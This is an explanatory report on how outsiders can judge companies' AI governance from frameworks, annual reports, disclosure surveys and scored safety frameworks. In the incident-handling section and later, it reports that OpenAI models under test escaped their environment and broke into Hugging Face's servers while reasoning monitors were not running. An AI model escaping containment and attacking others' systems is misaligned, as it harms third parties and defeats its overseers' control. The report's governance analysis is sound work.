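# Evaluating a company's AI governance from the outside: what public documents show and what standardised reporting could change

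## What does an outside evaluator want to know, and what is there to read?

A company's AI governance is the set of roles, rules, risk processes and checks by which it decides what AI to build, release and use, and how. Investors, government buyers, regulators, journalists and the makers of safety rankings often have to judge that governance without access to the company's internal records, so they work mainly from what it publishes. Some of the companies they examine, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Many more are listed companies, such as banks or retailers, that use AI somebody else built.

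### Who can stop a release?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know who at OpenAI can stop the release of a new model. The obvious place to start is the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models. According to an appendix, OpenAI's leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on each model the policy covers and recommends what to do. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. So the CEO seems to have the power to stop a release, subject to the board.

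In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, the Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the nonprofit that controls the corporation, and it can require safety measures up to halting a release. As of September 2026 OpenAI had not added this power to the framework, which still described a company with a single board.

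Fortune (2025) published an interview with the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and reported that the committee had four members. Kolter testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had also held up other models.

That answer is decent but incomplete, and assembling it took a policy document, two legal agreements, an interview and a trial transcript. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that determines the scope of that right. Outsiders also do not know when or why the committee asked for its two delays.

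It is easier to find who decides on deployment at Anthropic. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a ranking of nine developers.

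### The parts of AI governance

Decision rights (who may approve, delay or refuse) are one part of governance. An evaluator has similar questions about five other parts.

The risk process is how a company finds out how dangerous a system is before anyone makes decisions about it. At OpenAI, staff test a model's capabilities against two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Board oversight means that directors receive these findings and can overrule management. Directors who lack time and staff can make little use of that formal power. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit employs anyone specifically to help its committee of part-time directors.

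Internal audit is a unit inside the company that checks whether the controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists several benefits, including that auditors can examine controls on a model, on the system around it and on governance, and that they can continue this work as the technology changes.

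Incident handling covers how a company notices that something has gone wrong, who hears about it and what changes afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the attack. Whistleblowing channels let employees report a breach without going through the person responsible for it. Anthropic promises its staff anonymous reporting and a choice of recipients, at least one of whom must be a board member if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer.

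A company that uses AI but doesn't develop it has, or should have, the same parts. The evaluator asks, for example, who can refuse to buy a hiring tool, who checks the tool once it is running, and where an employee can report that it treats applicants unfairly.

### Who is asking, and why

The information an evaluator needs depends on the decision they have to make. An index maker grades several companies, so it needs the same facts about each. Investors decide whether to hold a company's shares and how to vote them, and many care about bad governance mainly because it can lead to lawsuits, fines and withdrawn products. A public buyer, such as a hospital or a ministry, decides whether to sign a contract for a particular system and on what terms. A company's general principles are of little help to that buyer unless someone can show how they apply to the system.

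Regulators decide whether a company has broken a rule and what to do about it. They sometimes have access to information that other outsiders do not. For example, OpenAI's restructuring agreements require its leaders to meet regularly with the attorney general's office, and nothing about what they discuss is public.

Journalists have to decide whether a claim is true and whether it matters, and they often start where two accounts conflict. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Someone without access to staff lists and reporting lines can do little to settle such a dispute.

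These people also want different things from an assessment. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, observed that commercial developers probably see assessment largely as voluntary management of business risk, while public-interest advocates want it to support enforcement. She also arranged assessments by independence, from the least independent, where assessors have direct, privileged access to the organisation, to the most independent, where they choose their own questions and publish whatever they find. An evaluator who works from public documents has that freedom but usually has less access to the organisation.

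### What there is to read

The main source on decision rights and risk processes at a frontier developer is its safety framework, the company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks. OpenAI says its framework is intended for the public, governments and industry peers. An evaluator can learn from a framework who is supposed to make decisions and which test results are supposed to trigger which safeguards, but not whether anyone followed the procedure.

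A company may also have two frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The evaluator then has to work out which document governs what. Not For Private Gain considers the newer framework narrower and weaker, and notes that OpenAI faces penalties under Californian law if it fails to comply with that framework.

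A system card, or model card, accompanies a particular model. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, describes these cards as structured documentation of a model's capabilities, limitations, training data and safety considerations, which companies publish for users, regulators and outside researchers. A card is indirect evidence about governance, since it shows which tests the company ran and whether outsiders took part but may not explain why somebody judged the results good enough. Anthropic now publishes a separate Risk Report every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this report differs from a system card because it assesses overall risk and gives the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment.

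Securities law requires listed companies to write annual reports for shareholders. These may name the board committee responsible for AI and the AI risks that management thinks could hurt the business, often in a few sentences among hundreds of pages. Sustainability reports are written for investors and others who follow a company's social and environmental effects, and can include AI ethics principles, a staff training programme or a figure for data-centre energy. For an ordinary company that uses AI, these two reports may be most of what an evaluator can read. A developer without listed shares may publish neither. OpenAI's restructuring agreements require it to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, which would be a partial substitute, but it had published none by September 2026.

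Policy pages and blog posts are less formal, and a company can change or add to them at any time. Anthropic's (2026) public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them within about three months. An evaluator who quotes the policy without a date may therefore be quoting a version that Anthropic has since replaced. Blog posts are written for customers, the press and the public, and can describe more recent practice than a framework can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from research through internal use to public release, along with its incident response. However, the company chooses what to write about and when, and has no duty to follow up.

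A questionnaire lets the evaluator choose the subject. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent 35 questions to the nine developers it was evaluating. The questions covered matters that companies seldom write about unprompted, such as the details of whistleblowing policies and the financial ties between a developer and its outside testers. Five replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

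### Disclosure, promise, practice and result

Disclosure is everything a company publishes about its governance, including promises about what it will do. Practice is what its staff actually do, and the result is what happens because of that practice, such as whether a dangerous model stays contained.

A small episode at Anthropic involves all four. The company had promised to evaluate its models every three months, but in practice it finished one round three days late. Anthropic disclosed this in October 2024, in a list of lapses that also included tests run without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses had resulted in minimal risk, and then changed the promised interval to six months. Volunteering the list counts in Anthropic's favour, but outsiders know about the practice only because Anthropic told them, and the judgement that the risk was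 minimal is also Anthropic's.

OpenAI's case from August 2026 is more mixed. Its Preparedness Framework said the company expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework required this, so the announced practice matched the promise. But eleven days later OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The company had therefore fallen behind on the update, if "expect" amounts to a promise. Neither fact shows whether the new safeguards work, which is a question about results.

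Evaluators' greatest risk is confusing what a company discloses with what it does, because they work from disclosures. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The table shows how the four possible combinations of disclosure and practice look from outside.

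| | Full documentation | Thin documentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong practice** | Looks well governed, and is | Looks badly governed, because nobody outside can see the careful work |
| **Weak practice** | Looks well governed until an incident, a leak or court testimony shows otherwise | Looks badly governed, and is |

Someone who has only the documents can see whether a company reports a practice, but not whether it has one. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, 0% for having a committee that advises management on risk decisions, with the note "No relevant quotes found". G42 may have no such committee, or it may have one that its framework leaves out. The zero is a fair mark for the document, but it is much weaker as evidence about the company.

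An evaluator can make the opposite error with a company that publishes a great deal. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring AI systems in internal use. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. One lapse does not put the whole company in the bottom row, but readers could not have spotted it from the earlier statements.

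Thin documentation should lower an evaluator's estimate of a company's controls somewhat, because a company with good controls usually has reasons to show them to customers and investors. How much lower depends on the subject. Companies rarely publish what they spend on protecting their models from theft, for example, and a careful company may have security reasons for saying little. Full documentation is useful even where practice is weak, because it gives outsiders something definite to hold the company to. Critics could fault OpenAI for the late update because OpenAI had put the expected order of events in writing.

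## How much of what companies publish about AI describes its governance?

Very little of what ordinary listed companies publish about AI describes its governance. Most of these companies use AI rather than build frontier models. An evaluator who wants to know who approves an AI system at such a company, or what happens when one fails, has to find a few useful passages among many that only mention the technology. Several recent studies have measured parts of this problem, and the most detailed covers the United Kingdom.

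### Sorting 9,821 annual reports

For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) collected 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 UK-listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026. Annual reports are a promising place to look because British law requires companies to describe their principal risks in them, and the board answers for the content. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates company reporting, also asks companies to describe risks specific to them, although its guidance isn't binding.

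The two researchers first ran a keyword search that kept only passages containing a term from a fixed list, such as "machine learning", "chatbot" or "Copilot", along with the two paragraphs on either side. That left 24,189 passages. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then gave each passage one or more labels. "Adoption" meant that the company was using AI at the time, "risk" that AI might cause some harm or loss, "vendor" that the passage named a supplier of AI, and "harm" that AI had already caused a specific incident. Passages that mentioned AI but fitted none of these labels went into a general category. The model could also discard a passage if the keyword had matched something unrelated to AI. For example, "ML" can stand for megalitres in a water company's report, and an "LLM" in a director's biography is a law degree.

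In a second stage, the model rated how substantive each passage on adoption, risk or vendors was. The table lists the three levels, with the researchers' examples for risk.

| Level | What the passage contains | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Text so generic that it could appear unchanged in another company's report | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" |
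| Moderate | A specific area of risk, but no mechanism or concrete response | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" |
| Substantive | A specific mechanism, together with a concrete control, a named system or a measurable target | The company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date |

None of the labels is specifically for governance. The closest is the label for substantive risk passages, because the model's instructions require these to describe both a risk and what the company is doing about it. An evaluator is looking for sentences like one explaining that every model in use must undergo a bias audit, which the risk committee reviews each quarter. Under the instructions, that sentence is substantive, while an announcement that the company has set up AI governance frameworks is boilerplate.

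### From 41.2% to 4.3%

In 2020, 2.8% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk. By 2025 the share was 41.2%, or 643 reports out of 1,561. Only 67 of those, 4.3% of all the reports from that year, reached the substantive level. Of the reports that mentioned AI risk, 78.5% were moderate and 11% were boilerplate, and the typical company named an area of risk without elaborating.

The proportion of reports mentioning AI risk that are substantive has been fairly steady, at about three out of 28 in 2020 and about one in ten since 2023. But finding the substantive ones takes much more reading than it did. An evaluator could get through the 28 reports from 2020 in a few days. By 2025, the number of reports to search had grown by 615, while the number of substantive ones had grown by 64.

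Many of the better passages are also not about how the company governs its own AI. The most common category of risk in 2025 was competition, which includes the fear that rivals will adopt AI faster. Cybersecurity came second, and those passages were often about criminals who use AI for phishing and fraud. A retailer could cover both subjects well without saying who approved the tool that screens its job applicants.

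The 4.3% figure also depends on how Jaworski and Sutton combined passages into a score for the whole report. They gave each report the most common level among its passages, and resolved ties in favour of the higher level. Suppose a bank's report contains one passage about a quarterly audit of its credit models and three that mention AI risks without any response. The report counts as moderate, and the audit passage doesn't affect the headline figure. Without the three weaker passages, the same report would have counted as substantive.

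The share of reports with at least one substantive passage on AI risk is a different figure, probably higher than 4.3%. It would be more useful to an evaluator, since one good passage can be enough to answer a question. Anyone can calculate it from the labels Jaworski and Sutton have published for every passage.

Larger companies are much more likely to mention AI risk in their reports. On the London Stock Exchange's Main Market, 57.8% of the 2025 reports mentioned it, compared with 6.4% on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies. AIM companies have fewer governance rules to follow and usually fewer staff to write about governance. Some may also use little AI, but that can't fully explain the gap, because 30.4% of AIM reports described using it.

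### What the sifting costs

Jaworski and Sutton tested the first stage of their method on 474 passages that a person had also labelled. Two measures of the model's performance are recall, the share of true cases it found, and precision, the share of the passages it flagged that were true cases.

For the adoption label, 147 passages described a company using AI, according to the human labels. Recall was 0.97, so the model found about 143 of them and missed four. Precision was 0.57, so those 143 made up 57% of the passages it flagged. It must therefore have flagged about 250 passages (143 divided by 0.57), about 107 of them wrongly.

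At two minutes each, checking all 250 flagged passages would take a person more than eight hours, with over three and a half hours spent on passages that don't describe adoption. That is still less than the nearly 16 hours needed to read all 474. The model did better on risk, where the same calculation gives about 120 flagged passages, including 22 mistakes. An AI agent could also do the second check, but someone would then have to review its work.

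More than a third of the passages from the keyword search (165 of 474) weren't about AI, and the model then had to identify them as irrelevant. The search also misses any company that writes about its "intelligent systems" without using a word on the list. The recall of 0.97 doesn't count these misses because it covers only passages that the search found.

The results are also approximate because only one person labelled the test passages. The researchers reviewed each passage where the model disagreed with that person and decided which was right, but this can't catch mistakes that both made. All the test passages came from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024, so it's unclear how well the method works on AIM companies.

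Agreement was also weak on the finer distinctions. The researchers divided the number of labels the model and the person shared by the number that either had used, so 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.73 for the basic labels but only 0.33 for the ten categories of risk. Jaworski and Sutton think much of this gap arose because the model assigned more labels than the person did, many of them valid. Even so, the ranking of competition above cybersecurity is less certain than the rise in mentions of AI risk.

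They give no agreement figure for the three levels of substantiveness, and they say the line between moderate and substantive is subjective. A stricter or more lenient reader might get 3% or 8% instead of 4.3%. But the gap with 41.2% would close only if the model had misclassified hundreds of reports in the same direction.

### American filings

Growth in the United States looks similar. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-K filings, the annual reports that public companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These filings have a standard structure that includes a section on risk factors. The share of companies that mentioned AI in that section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In 2024, companies averaged just 2.7 different sentences on AI risk, in risk sections that can run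 to a dozen pages or more.

The researchers' keyword search returned far fewer irrelevant matches than the British one. They checked a random sample of 385 matches and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. The British list was broader, with terms such as "autonomous" and "predictive analytics", which probably explains much of the difference. An evaluator who uses a broader list will find more unusual descriptions of AI, but will also have to discard more irrelevant matches.

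The researchers then read what 50 companies had written about AI risk for 2024, a total of 444 relevant sentences. Filings averaged 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competitive risks and five on risks to society, such as bias, misuse and system failure. As in the UK, most of the text was about risks to the company.

Ten of the 50 were the largest American technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which develop advanced models themselves. They tended to attribute societal risks to other people's misuse of AI, and described their own part in general or hypothetical terms. Meta, for example, warned that "there can be no assurance" that using AI would improve its products. Cognizant, an IT services company, was more concrete, writing that testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias requires significant investment and could reduce its profit margins. Readers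 at least learn from this that testing is a real expense, although Cognizant mentioned the testing because of its cost.

None of the 50 filings discussed dangerous capabilities of AI. The omission is striking in Alphabet's case because its subsidiary Google DeepMind has a safety framework on that subject. An investor who read only Alphabet's 10-K would not learn that the company considered such capabilities a risk.

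Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' study is strong evidence that American companies mention AI risk far more often than they used to. It found generic language in every group of companies but didn't measure how much, so it is weaker evidence about how substantive those mentions are.

### Which document to open

Both of these studies looked at a single type of document, but a company with a thin annual report could describe its AI governance in detail elsewhere. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a November 2025 study by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, examined more than 200 formal reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 others, such as banks, retailers and carmakers, and recorded where each topic came up. The table shows the percentage of the 50 companies that covered each topic in any document and in each type of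 report.

| Topic | Anywhere | Financial reports | Sustainability reports | AI reports and policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory risk | 84% | 82% | 8% | 0% |
| Cybersecurity and IT failure | 80% | 78% | 10% | 10% |
| Commitment to responsible AI | 64% | 30% | 36% | 52% |
| Fairness and bias | 64% | 36% | 22% | 44% |
| Board discussion of AI | 58% | 48% | 14% | 12% |

Financial reports are a good source on legal risk but not on most other aspects of AI governance. They cover the board, but the substantive descriptions were usually in proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, rather than in the 10-K. About half of the 50 companies described who manages AI below board level, most often in sustainability reports. Only about a fifth of the 50 did so in a financial report.

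Companies also publish this information in different places. One technology company put most of it in a dedicated AI report, while another used its sustainability report. An evaluator can't know beforehand where to look, so a thorough search has to cover every document. For the Partnership on AI's sample, that meant an average of four documents and at least 200 pages per company.

The percentages in the table are generous, because Allison-Hope and colleagues counted a topic as covered if a report contained any relevant language, and included borderline cases. Some companies wrote several paragraphs about AI, while others only added "such as AI" to a sentence about something else, and both counted. Companies often listed bias or privacy as a risk without saying how likely or severe it was, or whether it was getting worse. They gave almost no figures on how AI affected people. Some mentioned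 that they published system cards, but none included the findings in these reports.

Differences between industries explain only some of this variation, because similar companies in the same industry also differed. For example, one of six financial companies listed human oversight of its AI-based financial models as an important safeguard. The other five may have the same safeguard, since banks have long had to manage errors in their models, but readers couldn't tell from their reports. The Partnership on AI planned to use these findings to recommend what companies should disclose.

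### Strategies are common and controls are rare

The widest survey is the AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It is partly meant for investors. In *A new standard for AI adoption*, Fowler (2026), who leads the work at the foundation, wrote that many investors have trouble getting information from companies about their use of AI.

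*Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors around the world. The more its questions concerned daily practice rather than general intentions, the fewer companies had public evidence to answer them. Of the companies covered, 43.7% had public evidence of an AI strategy or guidelines, 40% of oversight by the board or a committee, and 31% of a team or other resource for AI governance. About 28% reported at least one kind of impact assessment for AI, and 12.4% reported a policy requiring human oversight of AI systems. Only 2.7% showed that they had a model registry, which lists the AI models a company uses, and 2.3% showed that employees had a way to complain about AI.

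These figures come mostly from public documents. A language model read each company's reports, policies and web pages and filled in the survey wherever it found explicit evidence, and analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. The initiative then invited companies to correct and add to the results. The report thanks 14 companies for actively sharing their practices, so for nearly all the others the results include only what an outsider could have found.

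The fall from 40% to 2.7% is therefore hard to interpret. Some companies have a committee and nothing underneath it. But committees are also much more likely to appear in public documents, because companies already describe their boards and committees to shareholders every year. A model registry is an internal tool that few readers would think to ask about.

When a company's documents were ambiguous or did not address a question, the foundation and UNESCO recorded "insufficient information" rather than "no". This distinction is easily lost when others repeat the results. The report found that 72% of companies do not report any AI impact assessment, but Thomson Reuters, the company behind the foundation, wrote in an article that 72% conduct none.

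The report is also inconsistent about the share of companies that follow a recognised AI governance framework. One page gives it as 28.7%, while the rest of the report gives 13%. The lower figure must be the intended one, because the page with the higher figure also states that nearly nine in ten companies name no framework.

The surveys also disagree about boards. The Partnership on AI found board discussion of AI at 58% of the companies it studied, while the initiative found oversight by a board or committee at 40%. The questions differ slightly, but the methods probably matter more. The Partnership on AI chose mostly very large companies and counted doubtful cases, whereas the initiative used a much broader sample and accepted only explicit statements. Anyone quoting these percentages should explain how vague statements were counted.

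Vodafone, one of the companies in the initiative's case studies, shows how a user of AI can describe its governance more fully. Its AI Governance Board, made up of senior leaders, is responsible for strategy, policy and dealing with threats. Its Responsible AI Office works with the privacy and security teams to check compliance. From this, an outsider knows which body to ask about a particular system. Knowing how often the board had turned a system down would be even more informative.

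### Why would a sensible company write generic text?

Companies have a good legal reason to be vague. In the United States, a false or incomplete 10-K can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe, the SEC has fined companies for misleading claims about their AI, and shareholders have sued others for failing to warn them properly about its risks. A broad warning that AI may cause problems offers some protection against both kinds of action. A company that writes that it audits every model each quarter has published something false if it misses a quarter, while a statement that it "monitors developments" is very hard to prove wrong.

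This may also explain why, in the American data, some 26% of companies mentioned AI under risk factors but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. A company that barely uses AI loses nothing by warning about it, but could be accused of exaggeration if it presented AI as part of its business.

Companies may also leave out details they consider commercially sensitive, as Jaworski and Sutton point out. A detailed account of how a bank detects AI-generated fraud, for example, would be useful to other banks and to fraudsters. A moderate passage may therefore come from a company that has a good control and has decided not to describe it.

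Annual reports also have several audiences. If a company reports that it reviewed all its AI systems and found twelve that needed fixing, a regulator might be reassured, but customers might wonder whether they had been using one of the twelve, and an unhappy customer's lawyer would want to know. It is easiest for people inside the company to agree on text that none of these readers will react to.

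Finally, a company may have little to disclose. Securities law requires companies to disclose material information, meaning information whose omission could change an investor's decision. A retail chain that uses AI to plan its inventory may control that AI well and see no reason to tell shareholders about it. Other companies may have only just started managing AI risk and have no controls to describe yet.

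The British data give some reason to think that annual reports can be a good place for detail about AI. Of the 2025 reports that described adoption of AI, 33.8% were substantive about it, compared with 10.4% of those that mentioned AI risk. The two figures aren't entirely comparable, because a risk passage had to describe both a problem and a response to count as substantive, while an adoption passage needed only to name or clearly describe a system and say what the company did with it. Even so, a company that can report how many employees use Copilot could also report who approved its use.

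If companies are vague because their controls are new, their reports should improve as the controls do, but if they are vague because it's safer, they will probably stay vague until somebody requires them to be specific. One test will come from the UK Corporate Governance Code, under which boards should declare whether their most important internal controls worked, for financial years beginning in 2026 or later. The Code doesn't mention AI here, but if a company relies on AI for something important, its board may find it difficult to make the declaration without looking at how the company controls it.

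### Why is there almost no reported harm?

The language model flagged seven of 9,821 British annual reports as describing actual harm from AI. Jaworski and Sutton read the nine passages involved and concluded that five, in four reports, described real incidents. Over the same period, well over a thousand reports warned that AI might cause harm or loss.

The count is a little uncertain. In the 474 test passages, the model applied the harm label 40 times and was wrong every time. Oddly, it then used the label only nine times in the full set of 24,189 passages, and Jaworski and Sutton don't explain the difference. The test passages contained no genuine case of harm, so we can't tell how many real cases the model would miss.

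Even if the count is right, it is almost no guide to how often AI goes wrong. An incident can be serious for the people affected and still be too small to matter to the shareholders of a large company. A company might also not know that AI caused a loss, or might describe the loss without mentioning AI, in which case the keyword search would miss it. Jaworski and Sutton conclude that the number almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents rather than how many there are.

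An evaluator should therefore give a company no credit for an annual report that mentions no incidents, and should look for them in enforcement records, court filings and incident databases instead. If one turns up, it's worth checking how the company described that risk in its annual report for that year. If it wrote that AI "could" lead to unfair decisions after a court had already found that it did, its other warnings may also describe things that have already happened.

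## Why are published safety commitments hard to check?

Safety frameworks are easier to search than annual reports, because almost everything in them concerns how a frontier developer manages the risks of its models. It is harder to tell what the company has promised, because many sentences describe steps it "may" take in circumstances it will judge for itself. The company can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes.

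### Twelve frameworks, 780 scores

Twelve companies have published the frameworks they promised at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers in May 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They took their criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing risk, and governance.

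The researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores. For each score, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. A criterion scores 0% if the company's framework doesn't mention it, 10% if the framework only acknowledges it, 50% if the framework sets out a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if the company meets the highest possible standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will". The researchers then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by importance.

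| Company | Overall | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **20%** |
| **Best provisions combined** | **54%** | **75%** |

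The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. (The study's abstract gives 51%, but its scores on the four parts would be 47%, 39%, 54% and 75%, which average 54%.) So most companies could promise much more by adopting provisions that others have already written.

It is less certain whether the companies could keep those promises. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five companies the researchers consider the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with weaker models can promise a strict response to dangerous capabilities without expecting to carry it out soon. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which may be one reason G42 came third.

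The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their practices. The scores are also becoming outdated. In their 2026 revision, the researchers still scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published newer versions than the ones scored. In its April 2026 version, Meta names a Director of Alignment and Risk and promises that person sufficient staff, money and computing power, so its governance score would probably be higher today.

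### Plenty of procedure, few people to check it

Governance has the widest gap between the median framework and the best available provisions, at 55 percentage points. Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. The companies write much less about anyone who could challenge that decision or check it afterwards. The median score for having an executive risk officer is zero, and only Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Officer, scores above 25%. Only G42 describes a full management committee for AI risk. OpenAI and Naver each score 90% for a board committee that oversees risk decisions, and no other company scores above 25%.

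Seven companies score zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scores highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework is subject to independent internal audit, but readers can't tell whether the auditors examine the actual risks and controls or only check that staff followed the procedure. Large listed companies usually have internal auditors, so the zeros for Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA may mean only that their documents don't link those auditors to the framework.

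All twelve companies also score zero on promising to let outside testers report their findings without interference, though such a promise would take little effort to write down. An evaluator who reads a favourable outside assessment of a model therefore can't assume the company would have allowed an unfavourable one to be published.

### Why SaferAI reads only the frameworks

For its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI read everything the companies had published, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues restricted the new study to frameworks because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something the company did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody listed in advance. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't know whether Anthropic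 still does it. Reading everything also favoured large companies, because they publish more. System cards varied too much in depth, even within one company, to score consistently.

This means the scores compare companies' promises more fairly but describe the companies themselves less well. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, and that lapse doesn't lower its score. Good practice doesn't raise a score either. OpenAI scored 90% for board oversight because of the wording of its framework, and the two delays its Safety and Security Committee requested didn't count towards that score.

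### Two sentences, five questions

A reader can check a commitment if it's clear who will act, what will trigger the action, what the action is, when it is due, and what evidence will show that it happened. Very few sentences in the frameworks meet all five conditions, but some come much closer than others.

A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, a model's safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" after the model's release. By comparison, under Anthropic's policy, as the Future of Life Institute recorded it in June 2026, "on approximately an annual basis" the company "will commission a third-party review" of whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

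| Question | Google DeepMind's safety cases | Anthropic's yearly review |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Nobody named | Anthropic commissions, an outside party reviews |
| On what trigger? | Somebody considers it necessary | About a year has passed |
| Doing what? | Updating the safety case, to an unstated extent | Checking compliance with the main procedures |
| By when? | No date | Roughly every 12 months |
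| Shown by what? | Nothing | A review exists, though this sentence doesn't promise to publish it |

If Anthropic went two years without a review, anyone could point out that it had broken its promise. Google DeepMind commits to updating a safety case when it considers an update necessary, so it could leave one untouched indefinitely and still comply. Anthropic's review, however, covers procedure and explicitly excludes whether the results were safe, so the company could pass every year with safeguards that don't work.

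Google DeepMind's sentence would be checkable if it read something like this:

> The AGI Safety Council will review the safety case for each released model at least every six months, and within 30 days of any confirmed case of serious misuse. Within 14 days of each review, Google DeepMind will publish the date, the council's decision and its reasons, including when the council leaves the safety case unchanged.

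The intervals are only examples, and "serious misuse" would need a definition. But the rewrite takes very little freedom away from the company. The council can still decide that nothing needs to change, as long as it decides by a known date and explains the decision.

### What a revision can hide

Google DeepMind weakened one of its commitments when it revised its safety framework. In version 2.0, the company had promised to update the safety case by red-teaming the model and revising its analysis of the threats. Stelling and colleagues noticed the change because the revision came while they were scoring the framework. xAI also revised its framework during the scoring, and the researchers found several places in both companies' revisions where the wording had become weaker or less specific.

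| Company | Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Who reviews risk decisions | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | When AI speeds up AI research dangerously | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| xAI | Telling law enforcement about a threat | Would notify "immediately" | "We may notify" |
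| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to it | No commitment |

The later version of a framework looks complete, so someone who reads only that version has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its framework in a post titled "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". The title has some basis, since the framework has gained material on manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, which the Future of Life Institute counts as progress. But an evaluator who relied on the announcement would have missed what the framework had lost.

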